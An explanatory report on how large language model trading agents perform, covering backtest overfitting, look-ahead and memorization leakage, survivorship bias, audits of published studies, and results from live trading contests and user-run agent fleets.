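Newer models find signals that perform better on new data, although their results still decline. In *AutoAlphaBench*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked nine recent models to develop signals for picking shares, usually with at most five backtests per signal. They then tested the signals on market data that the models could not access. The average Sharpe ratio was lower on these data in all 26 sets of results that allowed a comparison, but still positive in 24. The table averages the results across models.

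| How the agent chose what to investigate | Average Sharpe ratio in development | Average Sharpe ratio on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Freely | 2.24 | 0.81 |
| Within an assigned research direction | 2.39 | 1.52 |
| In sequence, with access to earlier ideas | 1.60 | 0.95 |

Models did worst when they chose their own directions, partly because some kept proposing the same idea. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose freely, three-quarters of its proposals were about liquidity, and its average Sharpe ratio fell from 2.22 to −0.06. When it was assigned directions, the ratio fell from 2.73 to 1.51.

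Five backtests give few chances of a good result by luck, so changes in the market may explain some of the decline. The models may also have started from published ideas that other people had already selected using past data. But if the models' training data covered part of the held-out period, even the lower figures could be too high.

More searching can help when some of the candidates are good. In a separate experiment, Deng and colleagues used development results to choose among the first three versions of each signal. When they chose among the first ten instead, the held-out scores of all four models rose, with Opus 5.5 going from 21.7 to 26.4. A strategy found with a large N can therefore still be good, but it needs a higher score to be credible.

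The best results from automated searches are much higher. *AQuA* (2026) describes a system that uses records of its earlier experiments to plan new ones. Its model for US shares had a Sharpe ratio of 2.50 on held-out data and about 2.0 in a walk-forward test, which repeatedly moves the test period forward in time. Those figures would be impressive if the researchers had chosen the model in advance, but less so if they had picked it as the best of many compared on the same held-out data.

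### Why the number of trials matters to the reader

Suppose a developer reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over three years. The chance that at least one worthless strategy would do this well depends almost entirely on how many the developer tried:

| Independent worthless strategies tried | Chance that at least one reaches 1.5 over three years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

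The reported result is identical in every row, so a reader who doesn't know N can't tell strong evidence from none. Bailey and colleagues compare this to an old fraud. A manager sends a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half that prices will rise and half that they will fall. Each month the manager drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and splits the rest again. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts and have no way of knowing that the other 10,230 received a wrong one.

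An honest developer can mislead people in the same way by forgetting the failures. AQR's *Machine Learning* recommends disclosing the results that the researcher discarded. For a trading agent, those include the results from every prompt, model, list of shares and test period that the developer tried and abandoned. A program can log its own backtests, but the log won't include what the developer tried before switching the program on.

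## What further errors arise when a language model is tested on past data?

A backtest can mislead even if the developer tried only one strategy and reported it honestly. The usual cause is look-ahead, where a simulated decision uses information that nobody had at the time. Look-ahead is older than language models, but they make it worse because they read news, whose timing is easy to get wrong, and because they may have learned during training what happened next.

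### A headline published at 16:05

US stock exchanges close at 16:00 New York time, and companies often publish their results shortly afterwards. Suppose a stock closes at $100, and at 16:05 a headline reports that the company earned more than analysts expected. The next day the stock opens at $103 and closes at $102.50.

Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, which puts the 16:05 headline in the same row as the $100 close. A program that trades on this row at the closing price buys at $100, five minutes before the news came out, and sells at the next close for a 2.5% gain. A trader who saw the headline and bought when the exchange reopened would have paid $103 and lost about 0.5%.

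Wang measured the size of this error with a simple rule on data from 2026. The rule buys a stock for a day after a headline says that the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and sells it short (bets on a fall) after a miss or a cut. The rule earned 32.0 bp per trade over 444 trades when Wang matched headlines by calendar date and traded from close to close. It lost 6.7 bp per trade over 458 trades when Wang made each headline available only from its publication time and traded from the next open. Trades on the 178 headlines published after the close earned an average of 103.0 bp in the first version and lost 8.3 bp in the second. They account for all of the faulty backtest's apparent profit, because its other trades lost money on average.

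This comparison changes both when the headline appears and the price of the trade. A second experiment separates the two. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash saw the evening's headlines before deciding at the close, but their orders still filled at the next open. Over the next five days, their decisions on stocks with an evening headline gained 0.00% relative to the S&P 500 fund. Measured from the earlier close, the same decisions gained 0.53%, though this was not statistically significant. A leaked headline therefore seems to matter mainly when the backtest also lets the agent trade at a price from before the news.

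The error can also make whole categories of news look useful. Wang used GPT-5.6 Luna to sort headlines into 22 groups by subject and by whether the news was good or bad. Five groups appeared to predict the next day's return, with t-statistics of at least 2, when the test used calendar dates, but none did when it used publication times. Switching to publication times also reduced the apparent gain from betting against companies with bad earnings news from 0.79% to 0.08%.

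Inputs other than headlines can also have misleading dates. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that a company may later revise its financial statements, and that an agent's stored memory may contain a summary written after the simulated trade. Each item needs to be labelled with the date it became available, which can be later than the date of the event it describes.

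### Replaying a run with a random future

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, has several defences against these leaks. It covers three periods in the US market: the rise of January to November 2026, the slow fall of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. The agent sees a headline only if it came out before the market closed. If a headline has a date but no time, the program treats it as published at the end of that day, which may delay the news but keeps the agent from seeing it too early.

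The code may still contain a mistake, so Wang checks each finished run as follows:

1. Choose a day in the test period and replace all later prices and headlines with random ones.
2. Replay the run with the model's recorded replies, without calling the model again.
3. Compare everything the program showed the model up to the chosen day with the original run.

Any difference means information from the future has reached the prompt. To test the check itself, Wang planted 48 leaks in 12 recorded runs, including the next day's returns and headlines timestamped four hours early. The check missed 12 of the leaks when the random future started at fixed points in each period. Those 12 lasted only a day, and the agents made decisions only every fifth day, so the check had tested the wrong days. It caught all 48 once the random future started on decision days.

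This is strong evidence that the program isn't leaking, but it can't rule out a leak from the model, because changing the later prices doesn't change what the model learned in training.

### Stock lists drawn up with hindsight

Wang's list of 56 stocks made results for 2020 look better because it left out companies that have since failed or shrunk, an error called survivorship bias.

The advantage shrinks as the test period gets closer to the present. Equal holdings of all 56 beat the S&P 500 fund by 22.9 percentage points in 2020 and 6.2 points in 2022, and trailed it by 0.7 points in 2026. The 2020 gap is too large to ignore, although differences in investment style may explain some of this pattern.

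Later information can also influence the selection of assets in less obvious ways. Xu and colleagues found that FinCon, a system in which several agents manage a portfolio, only considered stocks with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods, a rule nobody could have applied at the start of the test. The CryptoTrade paper justified its choice of cryptocurrencies with market values from June 2024, although its main tests cover 2023.

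*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) retested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on a fairer set of stocks. Its framework, FINSABER, covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that have since left the stock market, whereas the original FinMem test used five stocks over six months. The table shows the results when FINSABER picked stocks at random.

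| Strategy | Average annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the stocks and hold them | 6.7% | 0.32 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 |

When the framework instead picked stocks that had recently risen, FinAgent earned 14.0% a year, against 9.9% for holding them, but its Sharpe ratio was still lower, at 0.10 compared with 0.38. These figures are averages over many stocks and periods, so a few very large gains could have raised the average return without raising the average ratio much.

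Even the original test was hard to reproduce. FinMem had reported a gain of 61.8% on Tesla shares over about six months, but a rerun with GPT-4o gained 5.3%. Some of the difference may come from details that the earlier studies left out, such as trading costs. The 20-year test also has a weakness, because the models may have already read about most of that period. That should have helped the agents, which makes their poor results more convincing.

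### What the model remembers

Correct timestamps in the prompt don't stop a model from remembering events before its training cutoff, the date on which its training data end.

Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relationship. For windows after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero. The model also gave the right direction for 75% of the 2022 moves, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. Other models had memorized less, with 2022 correlations of 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B.

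A model may not use what it remembers, though. GPT-5.6 Luna made forecasts from the same market data with and without the companies' real names, and including the names did not improve the forecasts.

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) found a clearer effect on decisions. Jia gave 15 models monthly snapshots of the US economy, asked for trading ideas, and counted how often they bet on falling prices. A model that relied on the data alone would respond similarly whether or not it saw the date. But seeing the date made all six models from 2026 more pessimistic about crisis months than about calm ones. It had the same effect on four of the five models from 2025, but on none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it.

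Jia then attached false dates to the snapshots, five and a half years away from the real ones. The pessimism tended to follow the false date. The effect was largest in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, where the gap in pessimism between crisis and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the answers by false date than by true date. This looks like a general memory that 2008 was a bad year, rather than recall of particular prices. It could still distort a backtest, since an agent that turns cautious whenever it sees "September 2008" will appear to have good judgment.

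### What a fall after the cutoff shows

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that memory inflates trading results. It tested five published agents, all using GPT-4o, which has a training cutoff of October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in the middle two quarters of 2021, before the cutoff, and in the last two quarters of 2024, after it. The market rose by 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the second.

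Two periods with the same market return can differ in many other ways, such as how volatile prices were and which stocks led the rise. Each period lasted only six months, which is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well. All five agents did worse, but they shared a model and a market, so they aren't five independent tests.

*Profit Mirage* also reports two tests that don't depend on comparing periods. In the first, the models correctly answered 85% to 93% of questions about past prices and market events, depending on the type of question. In the second, the researchers altered the news, prices and indicators that the agents saw, and 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. The first test is convincing evidence that the models remember past data. The second is less convincing, because an agent that always predicted a rise would keep 100% of its predictions without remembering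 anything.

Zhang and Stadie (2026) make a more general objection in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. A model legitimately knows more about the world near its cutoff, so its forecasts may get worse further past that date even if it never saw any of the answers. Four leading models failed the usual before-and-after comparison on questions that had all resolved after their cutoffs, so memory could not have been the cause. Zhang and Stadie prove that a backtest alone can't separate this effect from leakage and skill.

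Their solution is to use outside information. If the exact cutoff is known, leakage should appear as a sudden drop there rather than a gradual decline. Comparable results known to be free of leakage can also serve as a control. With these methods, they found one sign of leakage concentrated at a cutoff, and no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that had seemed suspicious under the simple comparison. The fall reported in *Profit Mirage* is therefore consistent with memory, but its size does not measure how much profit memory added.

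### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to test only on dates after the model's cutoff, which removes the memory problem but leaves very little data for new models. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a cutoff of June 2026, so less than five months of Wang's 2026 period came after it. Over five months, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.5, so only exceptional skill would be detectable. A recent test period also can't show how the agent would have handled 2008 or 2020.

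Testers also need to know a model's training cutoff, which some vendors don't publish. Jia could compare the official cutoff with the point where recall collapsed for seven models. Recall collapsed three to eight months before the official date in five of them, at that date in one, and a month after it in one. The official date therefore looks like a reasonable starting point, although weak recall doesn't prove that later material was absent from training. Jia also warns that some recent services turn on retrieval or other tools by default, which could give a model the answers regardless of its cutoff.

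Hiding names and dates makes older periods more usable. In Wang's blind runs, stocks have labels such as S01, dates become day numbers and every price series starts at 100. The program also masks company names, famous executives and products in headlines. Named runs of the same period had a market beta 0.21 higher on average, so the names affected behaviour. But they had no more significant alphas than the blind runs, and their extra return of 1.3 percentage points may just reflect their greater market exposure.

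Blinding can't guarantee that a model won't identify the companies or dates in the data. Ren and colleagues describe research in which models worked out both from small clues. They also report that, in one case, removing company names from headlines improved GPT-3.5's results on past data, apparently because its general impressions of the companies had distracted it. A difference between named and blind results can therefore reflect distraction as well as memory, and the two effects may cancel out.

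*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) is more encouraging about anonymous data. Its agents scored stocks whose names were hidden, and a separate trained program turned the scores into trades. The paper reports an average Sharpe ratio of 1.40 over the first seven months of 2025. From 2024 to 2025, the system did well in volatile markets but had less alpha in steadily rising ones.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about the future doesn't work reliably. A more thorough approach is to train a separate model for each year, using only text published by then. Ren and colleagues report that one such model, ChronoGPT-Instruct, achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 in a portfolio that bought some shares and bet against others. Two models without the time limit achieved 1.53 and 1.76. The restricted model's ratio was 54% to 62% of theirs, so much of the apparent predictability remained without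 knowledge of the future.

The true share may be higher, since some of the gap could come from the restricted model being less capable rather than from leakage in the other two. But this was a test of a portfolio signal, not a complete trading agent, and it depends on accurate publication dates for the training text. Someone testing this year's best commercial model also can't expect the same result from an older or weaker substitute.

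### How many studies deal with these problems?

Few published studies report enough to rule these errors out. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) examined 91 papers on language models in trading, 75 of which contained a trading test. In 51 of those 75, the test period might have overlapped the model's training data, and 50 of the 51 did not control for the overlap. About half of the 75 deducted no trading costs. Zhang set the grading questions in advance, which makes selective reporting less likely, but language models graded the papers, and Zhang sells research tools in this area.

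Xu and colleagues looked at fewer papers in more detail, assessing 18 against six threats. Of the 108 judgements, 20 were "not applicable". The table shows the other 88.

| Threat | Papers assessed | Adequate | Partly reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of information and trades | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Model memory | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Choice of stocks or other assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
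| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Choice of configuration, and repeated runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Coverage of different market periods | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The review's text gives a different count for the last row, with only four adequate papers, because it grades FinCon and a system called TiMi as partial. The zeros are the same throughout the review. They partly reflect a strict standard, because a paper had to meet every requirement in all of its relevant experiments. On configurations, for example, it needed both a safeguard against picking the best result and at least three complete runs. FinMem repeated its trials five times, but it chose its risk setting by the highest return in the test period, which repetition can't correct.

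These grades describe what a paper reports, not how biased its results are. A study with no leak would still be graded "not reported" for memory if it never discussed the subject, and a fully documented study could still have a bug. Xu and colleagues didn't rerun any of the systems. They chose papers that would let them compare different designs, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common these problems are in the field.

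*The Alpha Illusion* (2026), a position paper by Ye, Han and colleagues, argues that public evidence can't yet distinguish real predictive ability from the effects of leaked information, omitted costs and short samples (quoted in harbourfrontquant, *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*). The paper includes a reproduction of TradingAgents, a well-known system. According to Xu and colleagues, accounting for costs reduced the system's Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22 over a year of trading five stocks.

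## What have trading agents done in live markets?

Testing agents on live prices avoids the memory problem that affects backtests. Since August 2025, companies and universities have run public contests in which several language models start with the same sum and trade the same market. Most agents made money in US stocks while stocks were rising, and most lost money in cryptocurrency and prediction markets. The fullest record comes from two fleets of agents that members of the public set up for themselves, and most of those agents also lost money.

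### Alpha Arena

The startup Nof1 began the best-known contest, Alpha Arena, on 18 October 2025. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 wrote that it aimed to find out whether a model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. Six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency perpetual futures on Hyperliquid for 17 days. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), the models all had the same prompt and market data, no news, and a leverage limit of 20×. At that limit, a 5% move against a position wipes out the money behind it.

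Two of the six models made a profit. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22.3% and DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 30.8%, xAI's Grok 4 lost 45.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 56.7% and GPT-5 lost 62.7%. Together, the six accounts lost 28% of their $60,000.

The models traded very differently. Qwen3-Max made only 43 trades and was out of the market most of the time, but it tended to use high leverage when it traded. Gemini made 238 trades, and fees and slippage added to its trading losses. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini bet on falling prices more often than the others, while Claude rarely did. Most accounts went from profit to loss when the market fell around 22 October. Nof1 didn't include an account that simply held bitcoin, so it is hard to separate losses caused by the models' mistakes from those caused by the market's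 fall.

Nof1 held a second run, Season 1.5, from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks and the Nasdaq-100 index. Each model entered four contests at once, with a separate $10,000 in each. One contest had no special rules, one enforced strict stop-losses, one showed each model its rivals' balances and ranks, and one lifted the leverage limit.

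Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026), which reprinted a Bloomberg article. Together, the accounts lost about a third of their money, roughly $107,000. Grok 4.20 had the best result, a 34.6% gain in the contest that showed rivals' ranks. It gained 12.1% across all four contests, so its other three accounts averaged less than 5%. Grok made 158 trades in its winning account, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. Seeing the rankings may have made Grok more patient, but the contest isn't enough to show that it did.

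Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, told Bloomberg that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves" and need elaborate software and data around them to have a chance. Nof1 plans to sell a system for building trading agents, so it has a financial interest in that conclusion. Season 2, which will let models search the web and reason for longer, had not begun by late November 2026.

### Simulated accounts in rising stock markets

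Agents have done better in stocks, though almost always with simulated money. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models over 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each day, an agent read prices, news and a list of its holdings, then divided its money among 15 large US stocks and cash. It couldn't borrow or bet on falling prices. All 21 models made money, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3% and a median of 3.6%.

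The simulator charged no trading costs, and the results table includes no market index for comparison. All 21 portfolios gained and none could bet against the market, so the gains most likely came from a rising market.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the agents were guessing at random. They replaced each day's portfolio with the one the agent had held several days earlier, which should have done worse if the agent was responding usefully to new information. On the prediction market Polymarket, the delay reduced returns by about 2%. In stocks it made little difference, and a two-day delay improved the average return by 0.03%. The agents' daily adjustments to their stock portfolios therefore seem to have added very little to their returns.

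*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared six agents with the market. The agents started with little more than current prices, a list of their holdings and a set of tools, and had to search for any news themselves. They traded US stocks hourly, and Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies daily.

| Model | US stocks, 1 October to 7 November 2025 | Chinese shares, same period | Cryptocurrencies, 1 to 14 November 2025 |
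|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 9.6% | 1.3% | −14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.4% | −1.2% | −12.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 0.8% | −15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | −3.5% | −16.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.4% | −3.9% | −16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.1% | −1.5% | −18.6% |
| Market benchmark | 1.9% | 1.7% | −14.3% |

Three agents beat the market in US stocks, none did in Chinese stocks and one did in cryptocurrencies. MiniMax-M2's lead of 7.7 percentage points in US stocks is the most impressive result, but an account this volatile typically swings by about 8 points over five weeks.

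A few decisions can shape an agent's results in such a short test, as they did for DeepSeek-V3.1. On 10 October, its agent found news of a tariff threat against China, cut technology stocks from about 99% of its portfolio to 70%, and moved 17% into cash. This protected it from much of that day's sharp fall. Two weeks later, its Chinese portfolio missed a rally because the agent had moved into banks and traditional energy companies after reading a single news report.

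DeepSeek also did well in a seven-week test of US stocks from 19 November 2025 to 9 January 2026. In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave each agent $10,000 of simulated money and let it trade every hour. DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, compared with about 4.3% for an S&P 500 fund. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7% and GPT-5 lost 1.0%, apparently because both sold during a fall in November and were slow to buy again. DeepSeek beat two funds run by well-known investors, Bill Miller and Cathie Wood, which gained about 10% and 8%, though two funds can't represent professional investors in general.

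Sometimes an agent earns less than the market but takes less risk. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports two months of Agent Market Arena, in which agents made simulated daily trades in Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether. Each agent paired one of four frameworks, which differed in their prompts, memory and division of labour, with one of five models. The simplest framework, running GPT-4.1, made 40.8% on Tesla, less than the 46.9% from holding the stock. But its maximum drawdown was 4.4%, compared with 6.3% for the stock, and its Sharpe ratio was slightly better. It also gained 3.8% on BioMarin while the stock fell 6.9%.

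Qian and colleagues concluded that the framework influenced results more than the model did. The model still mattered, though. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same simple framework made only 10.6% on Tesla. The paper describes "hold" as keeping the current position, but its scoring formula gives an agent no gain or loss on days when it chooses to hold. The formula also leaves out trading costs.

*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent contest in which GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max paper traded 17 US stocks and six cryptocurrencies from 13 April to 13 May 2026, making a decision every four hours. In the version that gave the agents written trading rules, all five made gains, ranging from 3.1% for Grok to 5.8% for DeepSeek. A rising market could easily explain five similar gains on the same 23 assets.

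Zhao and colleagues ran each model in several versions, so their test also shows how much the operating layer matters. Replacing a single agent with a team under a manager raised the returns of GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini by 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points but lowered Qwen's by 4.4. The maximum drawdown increased for all four. These changes are about as large as the gaps between models, but they ran each version only once, so some of the difference is probably luck.

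Written rules did not reliably constrain the agents. The share of decisions that met all the hard rules ranged from 61% for Qwen to 89% for Gemini. Agents often broke the limit on how much of one asset they could hold because they miscalculated the size of the position after the trade, not because they ignored the rule.

### Prediction markets and currencies

The 21 models in *LiveTradeBench* also traded ten markets on Polymarket, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price roughly implies the event's probability. Only four models made money. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most, 20.5%, but the median model lost 22.4% and the worst lost 57.6%. GPT-4.1, the most profitable model in stocks, lost 33.7%. In the market on whether Russia and Ukraine would agree to a ceasefire in 2025, most agents abruptly switched from "no" to "yes" on 13 October and made no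 profit from the switch.

A model's Sharpe ratio in stocks was almost unrelated to its Sharpe ratio on Polymarket. Its rank on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, also didn't predict its returns. The correlation with returns was 0.05 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket, and with only 21 models, neither is clearly different from zero.

Results were more mixed in a foreign-exchange test by the University of Hong Kong's business school. *Testing AI in the Real World* describes ten models that each started with $100,000 in April 2026 and traded for six weeks. They could trade major currency pairs, precious metals and the S&P index, with the same leverage settings and no prescribed strategy. The school didn't say in its announcement whether the money was real.

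Qwen3.5 Plus gained the most, 9.9%, though one passage of the announcement gives Kimi K2.5 the highest return. Kimi and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite also did well. GPT-5.4 kept its positions small and ended near where it started. Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax's model had substantial losses, and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost the most, 15.1%. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, compared with 500 to 800 for the three leaders. But trading less didn't always lead to higher returns, since Grok-4.1 Fast made only about 200 trades and wasn't among the leaders.

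### How common are profitable agents?

The blog Flat Circle has followed 11 of these arenas. At least one model made money in each, but the median model was profitable in only two. Headlines about a winning model are therefore easy to find, but they are weak evidence of how a typical agent performs.

The top model also changes from test to test. Qwen3-Max won the first Alpha Arena, which ended in early November 2025, but lost more than the market in *AI-Trader*'s cryptocurrency test that same month. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest return in the rule-following version of *LiveMACE* and the lowest in the Hong Kong test, which ran during part of the same period.

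Public contests may underestimate what agents can do. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the arenas' agents lack proprietary research and good trade execution, and should do better inside a leading hedge fund. Alexander Izydorczyk of NX1 Capital has not seen a trading bot with a lasting edge, but expects that anyone who builds one will keep it secret. That is plausible, but it means the lack of public evidence can't count against the idea that such a bot exists. None of these contests included a model from the second half of 2026, so they don't show how the newest models would do.

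### Two fleets with thousands of agents

Contests usually run one agent per model, but the two systems that Barton and colleagues studied ran hundreds or thousands of agents, which users set up with different strategies. Their laboratory, DX Research Group, built and operates both systems, and almost all of the data come from its own records. The laboratory reports heavy losses and has retracted three of its findings, so it doesn't appear to be hiding bad news, but nobody outside it can check most of the results.

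DX Terminal Pro ran from 26 February to 18 March 2026, with real ether in 3,505 user accounts, or vaults. The agents traded 12 memecoins that the organizers had created for the event. Users could change their settings and strategy, withdraw idle ether or pause their agent, but they couldn't choose trades. Every agent ran the same Qwen model from Alibaba. A periodic "reaping" removed the weakest token from the market and compensated its holders.

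Only 16.2% of vaults finished in profit. The median vault ended with about 49% of its starting value, although owners together withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited. Larger vaults doing better or leaving more of their ether idle could explain the difference. Because only agents traded these tokens, one vault's gain came mostly from other vaults' losses, and the 2.3% fee on every swap reduced the vaults' combined value. A vault that swapped its whole value 30 times would have lost half of it to fees alone.

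The second system, DXAP, started on 8 June 2026 and was still running when the study's data ended on 15 August. Its agents traded about 100 perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, mostly with $10,000 of simulated money each. Users created between 500 and 599 agents, with about 100 active at once. The analysis also includes 5,035 real-money fills from six users. On 22 July, 86 of the 91 active agents used Qwen3.7-Plus, so the results from both systems mainly describe two models from one company. In a separate replay of recorded situations, however, leading models showed no measurable difference in decision quality.

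By 26 July, the DXAP agents had lost $217,000 in total at a standard fee of 5.5 basis points (bp) per order. Without fees, they would still have lost $148,000. No user was in profit overall on 12 July.

### Comparison with human traders

Barton and colleagues compared the DXAP agents with ordinary Hyperliquid accounts holding between $1,000 and $100,000. The figures below for the share of accounts in profit are weekly, and the others cover four days in August.

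| Measure | DXAP agents | Human traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per trade | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Median holding time | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Accounts in profit over the week | 15% | 53% |
| New positions that bet on a rise | 78% | 60% |

The agents held positions for about as long as the humans did, but bet on rising prices more often. Their positions were also about four times as large relative to their accounts. If the market fell that week, these differences could explain much of the gap in returns.

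The human traders in the sample probably did better than average. They came from the exchange's leaderboard, and 53% of their accounts made money, while most studies find that a large majority of retail traders lose money. The sample may also include automated accounts. The agents' simulated orders had no slippage, which made their results look better. A more representative human sample could shrink the gap, and realistic execution prices could widen it, so the 41% and 50% are best read as a comparison of these two groups in one week.

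### Leverage that ignored risk

Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed DXAP positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had been moving in the 24 hours before the trade.

| Volatility before the trade | Typical hourly move | Median leverage | Positions liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.31% | 5.0× | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5.0× | 2.2% | −0.34% |
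| Third | 0.70% | 5.0× | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5.0× | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5.0× | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Highest | 1.75% | 5.0× | 4.3% | −0.98% |

A 20% move against a 5× position wipes out the money behind it. In the calmest group, a move that size is about 13 times the typical daily move of about 1.5%. In the most volatile group, the typical daily move is about 8.6%, so a 20% move is only a little over twice as large. A careful trader would use less leverage there, but the agents used the same amount and often took slightly larger positions. Returns got worse with volatility even among positions that were not liquidated.

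Leverage depended mainly on how the user set up the agent. Each step up on the five-point risk slider added about 0.4× to leverage on average, and when users specified leverage in their written strategy, agents followed it closely. Recent profits and market conditions had much less effect.

Most liquidations came from agents that followed momentum strategies and had trading frequency set to the maximum. These agents held about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations, or 62%. About 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with 1.4% of all other positions. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions.

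Seventy agents held positions with these settings, but a few of them may account for many of the liquidations. Users chose their own settings, and those who wanted constant momentum trading may have asked for other risky behavior too, so lowering the frequency slider on the same agents might not have removed the risk.

The laboratory tried to make agents more careful by requiring them to calculate how far the price was from liquidation before opening a position. The agents did so in only 45% of cases, and it didn't change the size of their positions. Agents that stated the distance were liquidated more often (5.8% compared with 1.2%), probably because they mostly did the calculation when planning an aggressive trade.

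### How displays and prompts changed trades

DXAP's list of market movers contained nine assets: the top three gainers, the top three losers and the three most traded. These assets accounted for 46.5% of new positions, about five times the share expected from random choice. This alone doesn't show that the list caused agents to choose them, because agents might have picked big movers anyway.

Agents chose the third-ranked gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't listed (confidence interval 1.49 to 2.06). This is better evidence, because the display almost certainly caused the gap. A gradual decline in interest down the ranking wouldn't produce such a sudden drop exactly where the list ended.

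Agents tended to follow recent price moves, but this didn't make money. In the four hours before an agent opened a position, the price had moved an average of 1.4% in the direction of its bet. In the next four hours, it moved an average of 0.07% against the bet, which is not clearly different from zero.

Small changes to a prompt had similarly large effects before DX Terminal Pro opened. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, describe 24 revisions over about three weeks. When they moved a sentence about the 2.3% fee, unchanged, from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of agents' reasoning texts that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. Fees were also the main reason for about a third of decisions not to trade, until the developers put the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10% to 50% next to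 the fee in the prompt.

Another prompt included rough minimums for how often agents should do nothing. Agents treated these as strict rules, and those with the activity slider at its highest setting traded less than those with it in the middle. Replacing the numbers with comparative wording fixed the problem.

In a third case, a token called DOGPANTS crashed during a reaping, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours even though holders were due compensation. The developers added an explanation of the payout to the prompt, and the share of available ether that agents invested later rose from 43% to 78%. These experiments took place before launch. The developers sometimes changed several things at once, so the exact effect of each change is uncertain.

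### Gains that disappeared

43.2% of DXAP positions were up at least 3% at some point within 24 hours of opening. Almost half of these closed at a loss, and only 13.3% kept at least half of their largest gain.

If prices had moved at random, with the volatility in the table above, about 42% of positions would have been 3% ahead at some point in the first day, which is almost the same as the agents' 43.2%. The largest gain is also a harsh standard, because nobody can reliably sell at the highest price of the day. These results therefore don't show that the agents were good at picking trades and bad at ending them.

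Barton and colleagues tested a simple alternative to the agents' own exits, in which a stop closed each position after a 2% loss and a target closed it after a 4% gain. An agent that bought at $100 would sell at $98 or $104, whichever came first. The average result improved by 39.0 bp per position, with a confidence interval from 21.3 to 56.5 bp. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. The rest came from positions that were not liquidated, which improved by 16.6 bp on average.

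The rule did not make the agents profitable. If prices move at random, a position reaches the 2% stop twice as often as the 4% target, so the average profit is zero before fees. The rule can prevent a disastrous loss, but it can't make up for poor choices about what to buy. Barton and colleagues tested 16 exit rules, and the best still lost 9.5 bp per position. That is close to the 11 bp in fees for opening and closing a position, as one would expect from agents that can't predict prices.

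Even a simple stop depends on working software. During one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. The laboratory now wants to combine the purchase and its stop in a single order, so that an agent can't open a position without protection.

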